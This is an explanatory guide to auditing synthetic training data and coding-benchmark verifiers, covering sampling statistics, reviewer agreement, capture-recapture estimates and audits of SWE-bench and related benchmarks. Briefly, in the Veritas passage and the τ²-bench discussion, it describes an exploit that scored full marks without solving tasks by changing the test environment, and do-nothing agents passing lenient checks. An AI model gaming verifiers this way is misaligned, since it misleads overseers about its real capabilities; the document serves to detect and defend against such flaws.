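People who know the subject, or models from an unrelated family, judge each item. They should solve the problem before they see the stored answer, because a plausible answer is easy to accept. They should also record whether each defect could change a verdict, because a count of defects shows little about how much harm they do. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 12.4 defects per site in 500 websites that language models had generated as practice environments. Invalid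 or placeholder content was one of the most common kinds. Missing controls and steps were rarer but the most likely to make a task impossible. The share of feasible tasks rose from 48.6% to 94.8% after the researchers repaired the websites.

### From counts to error rates

Suppose a builder sampled eight answers to each problem and kept the 40,000 problems on which at least six agreed. An auditor checks 400 of the kept problems and 100 of the 20,000 rejected ones.

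| Group | Items | Checked | Result | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 answers agree | 28,000 | 200 | 6 wrong | 840 wrong |
| 6 or 7 agree | 12,000 | 200 | 24 wrong | 1,440 wrong |
| Rejected | 20,000 | 100 | 35 sound | 7,000 sound |

The dataset's estimated error rate is 5.7% (2,280 out of 40,000). Pooling the two samples of kept items would overstate it at 7.5% (30 out of 400), because problems with six or seven matching answers make up half of the pooled sample but only 30% of the dataset.

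If *W* is a group's share of the dataset, *p* its observed error rate and *n* the number of items checked, the standard error of the overall rate is

√(Σ *W*² *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7² × 0.03 × 0.97/200 + 0.3² × 0.12 × 0.88/200) ≈ 0.011.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 2.1 percentage points, so the dataset probably contains between 1,400 and 3,100 wrong items. The same calculation for the rejects gives 5,100 to 8,900 lost problems. When a count is small, an exact binomial interval is better. For 6 errors in 200, the exact interval is 1.1% to 6.4%, while the formula above gives 0.6% to 5.4%.

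With separate rates, the builder can see how a stricter pass mark would change the dataset. Requiring all eight answers to agree would lower the error rate to 3%, but it would discard about 10,600 correct items along with 1,400 wrong ones.

The 5.7% is the share of kept items that are bad, not the filter's false acceptance rate. The original pool contained about 15,300 bad items, and the filter rejected 13,000 of them and accepted 2,280, or 15%. It also rejected 7,000 of the pool's roughly 44,700 sound items, or 16%. An audit should report both rates with their intervals, because changing the pass mark usually lowers one and raises the other.

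These intervals only cover the luck of the draw. Reviewers also make mistakes, and the auditor can measure them by mixing in control items, some with planted defects and some known to be sound. If reviewers flag a share *d* of the planted defects and a share *f* of the sound controls, a corrected error rate is

(observed rate − *f*)/(*d* − *f*).

With *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.02, the 5.7% becomes 4.7%. The correction lowers the estimate even though the reviewers miss a fifth of the defects, because nearly all the items are sound and a 2% false alarm rate therefore produces more false alarms than there are missed defects.

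*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) used controls to test models as judges. Judges from three model families decided whether a written review had reported a particular defect. The controls were findings written by a fourth family, which the judges should credit, and six sham defects per document, which they should not. The judges did not know which items were controls.

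The correction assumes that reviewers do as well on ordinary items as on controls, but evidence conflicts on whether planted defects are easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites an argument that planted defects are much easier to find. Andrews, Briand and Labiche later found that hand-planted faults seemed harder for tests to detect. The auditor should therefore publish the uncorrected rate as well.

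### How far reviewers agree

At least two reviewers should judge some of the same items without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose reviewers A and B check 200 items with these results:

| | B flags the item | B passes it |
|---|---|---|
| A flags the item | 10 | 10 |
| A passes it | 5 | 175 |

They agree on 185 items, or 92.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance agreement, much as CAPA does for the answers of two models:

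κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e)/(1 − *p*_e).

Here *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e is the agreement expected by chance. A flags 10% of the items and B flags 7.5%, so *p*_e is 0.10 × 0.075 + 0.90 × 0.925 = 0.84, and κ is 0.085/0.16, or about 0.53.

A low kappa often means that the reviewers understand the instructions differently, and the auditor should resolve that difference before using their counts. A high kappa is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

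### Defects that both reviewers miss

The table can also yield an estimate of how many defective items neither reviewer found. Assume that all the flags are correct. A found 20 defective items and B found 15, with 10 in common. B therefore caught half of the items that A found. If B also caught half of all defective items, there must be 30 in total:

*N* = (20 × 15)/10 = 30.

The reviewers found 25 different items between them, which leaves 5 undiscovered. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations from how many marked animals they catch again. Chapman's version is less biased for small counts. It adds 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 29.5 here, and it still works if the reviewers found none of the same items.

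The estimate assumes that A and B find defects independently. Suppose there are 60 defective items, and 30 of them rest on a misreading that A and B share, so neither reviewer can see them. Among the other 30, A finds 20 and B finds 15, including 10 that both find. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 30, half of the true number. If A and B had been independent across all 60 items, they would have had only about 5 finds in common, and the estimate would have been 60. The estimate is also too low when some defects are harder to find than others, for the same reason that program versions fail together on hard inputs.

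El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 48 combinations of reviewer skill and defect difficulty, each with 30 defects. They found that Chapman's estimator was the best guide to whether a document needed another inspection. But their simulated reviewers worked independently on any given defect, so the result does not cover reviewers with a shared blind spot.

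Tests on real documents were less encouraging. Briand and colleagues used NASA software professionals' inspections of requirements documents with known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the methods was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count disease cases from two registers and the same doctor reports to both. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because the dependence between two can't be measured without a third. For a dataset audit, two models from one family plus a person would be better than the two models alone. When reviewers are likely to share blind spots, the auditor should treat the capture-recapture estimate of the number of errors as a minimum.

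### What repeated audits of SWE-bench found

SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 software-repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task consists of a reported issue and the tests that developers wrote when they fixed it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Before starting, each developer had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labeled carefully.

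Three developers rated each task for unclear wording and unfair tests, on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and dropped the task if that rating was 2 or higher. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One test, for instance, required a warning message whose exact wording the original developers had settled in a discussion that a solver could not see. Altogether, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks and selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

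This rule also removes sound tasks. If each developer wrongly flagged 15% of them, independently of the others, the rule would drop 39% of all sound tasks. OpenAI accepted this and said the filter was likely overzealous. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the developers removed impossible tasks and not merely hard ones.

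Many flawed tasks survived nonetheless. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They judged 59.4% of these tasks flawed:

- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the implementation that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed.
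- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not request.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. But those 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. This selection also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because models usually pass them.

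Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for lenient tests by having GPT-4o write extra ones. They ran these on the developers' own repair and on models' repairs that had passed the original tests, and two of the researchers inspected each task where the results differed. The team found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak, and 92 of the 584 passing repairs for those tasks were wrong. One original test, for example, covered data with gaps in both columns but not data with gaps in only one. Fixing the program that reads the test results exposed more wrong repairs, bringing the total to 169. Generating the extra tests cost an average of $1.60 per task.

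A task can be broken even if a model has solved it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model's reasoning identified the software version that had introduced it. A filter that keeps every task solved at least once can therefore keep a broken public task that a model has memorized.

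OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken. Panels of five engineers, who formed their own opinions before reading the automatic analysis, judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that accept incomplete work, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

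OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so this figure leaves out any defects among the other 445. If 5% of those were also broken, the total would rise by about 22 tasks. Checking a random sample of 100 would have given a rough estimate. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the whole set, which classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. This category is narrower than "broken" because it excludes tasks with lenient tests, which are easy to pass.

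The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

### Running known solutions through the verifier

Reviewers who only read a verifier can miss what it does when it runs. The auditor should therefore also run it on solutions whose correctness is known, including the reference solution, an empty attempt, attempts with one planted fault, and valid solutions that differ from the reference. For their benchmark of model-written verifiers, Yin and colleagues screened the original verifiers with six checks that use such solutions, which they call Verifier4Verifier.

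| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Replay | The verdict on every solution matches the label that the researchers gave it in advance |
| Repeatability | A second run from the same starting state gives the same verdict |
| Provenance | Every recorded verdict has a link to the exact solution and verifier version |
| Consistency | Solutions that look identical to the verifier never have opposite labels |
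| Trivial baselines | The solutions expose a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference |
| Mutation testing | After a change to one condition in the verifier, at least one verdict changes |

When a verdict and a label disagreed, the researchers checked the task's requirements to decide which was wrong. They excluded 45 of 267 tasks because of defects in the original material. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In five other tasks, the answer key contradicted the rules about optional arguments. The last three came from SWE-bench, where an empty test report earned full credit.

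A single fault in the code that runs the tests and reads their results can spoil dozens of tasks whose own tests are fine. An auditor should therefore check this shared code before checking individual items, and find out whether a submission can alter it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task, because the submitted code could change the environment in which the tests ran.

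Veritas is a system for writing verifiers, and its developers needed trustworthy labels to test it. They certified a task only if it passed a series of gates:

- The official verifier accepts the reference solution.
- It accepts some of the prepared solutions and rejects others.
- When the researchers delete one of its checks, at least one solution exposes the change.
- A person has examined every verdict that contradicts the intended label.
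- Three runs give the same verdicts.

The researchers applied all five gates to two benchmarks and some of them to two others. Three of the six people who worked on Veritas also worked on Verifier4Verifier, so the similarity between the two procedures is not independent support for either.

The researchers made barely wrong solutions by removing one step from the reference solution or slightly changing one value. They made different but valid solutions by adding something harmless, such as an extra database query. The table shows the defects they confirmed by running solutions through the official verifiers of six benchmarks.

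| Benchmark | Official verifier | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | A separate program for each task | 82 | 27 tasks |
| τ²-bench | Comparison of databases and expected actions | 146 | 57 tasks |
| DeepSWE | Hand-written checks | 106 | 36 tasks |
| MCP-Atlas | One language model as judge | 500 | 72 tasks with changing verdicts on identical input; 47 with a correct paraphrase rejected |
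| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tests on the final state | 33 | 6 tasks |
| TB-Science | Tests on the final state | 39 | 3 tasks |

In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, 33 verifiers rejected an empty attempt but accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. On average, they caught about half of these flawed solutions. On another 24 tasks, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison, and on 23 of them it gets full marks.

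Checks written by people can also be unreliable. People wrote DeepSWE's checks to accept any working implementation, and Zhang and colleagues considered them the strongest official verifiers they examined. Yet on 36 of 106 tasks, the reference repair still got full marks after the researchers removed a block of its changes. The repair also passed with a single line removed on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the line was only a comment or documentation, so the researchers did not count them.

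Official verifiers were more often too lenient than too strict, but model-written verifiers tend to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers Veritas produced accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. An audit of a synthetic dataset therefore needs many valid alternative solutions as well as planted faults.

Models can help find suspicious code, as long as someone checks their reports by running the code. For Agents' Last Exam, a model read about 43,000 lines of verifier code and reported 723 possible defects. A second agent tried to refute each report and rejected any that remained in doubt, which left 158. The researchers then built and ran counterexamples for 70 of the reports. They confirmed 36 and refuted 2. The other 32 gave no clear result, mostly because the reference solution did not get full marks in their environment. One confirmed defect was in a verifier for a survival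 analysis, which searched the submitted script for certain patterns without running it. The verifier accepted a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers.
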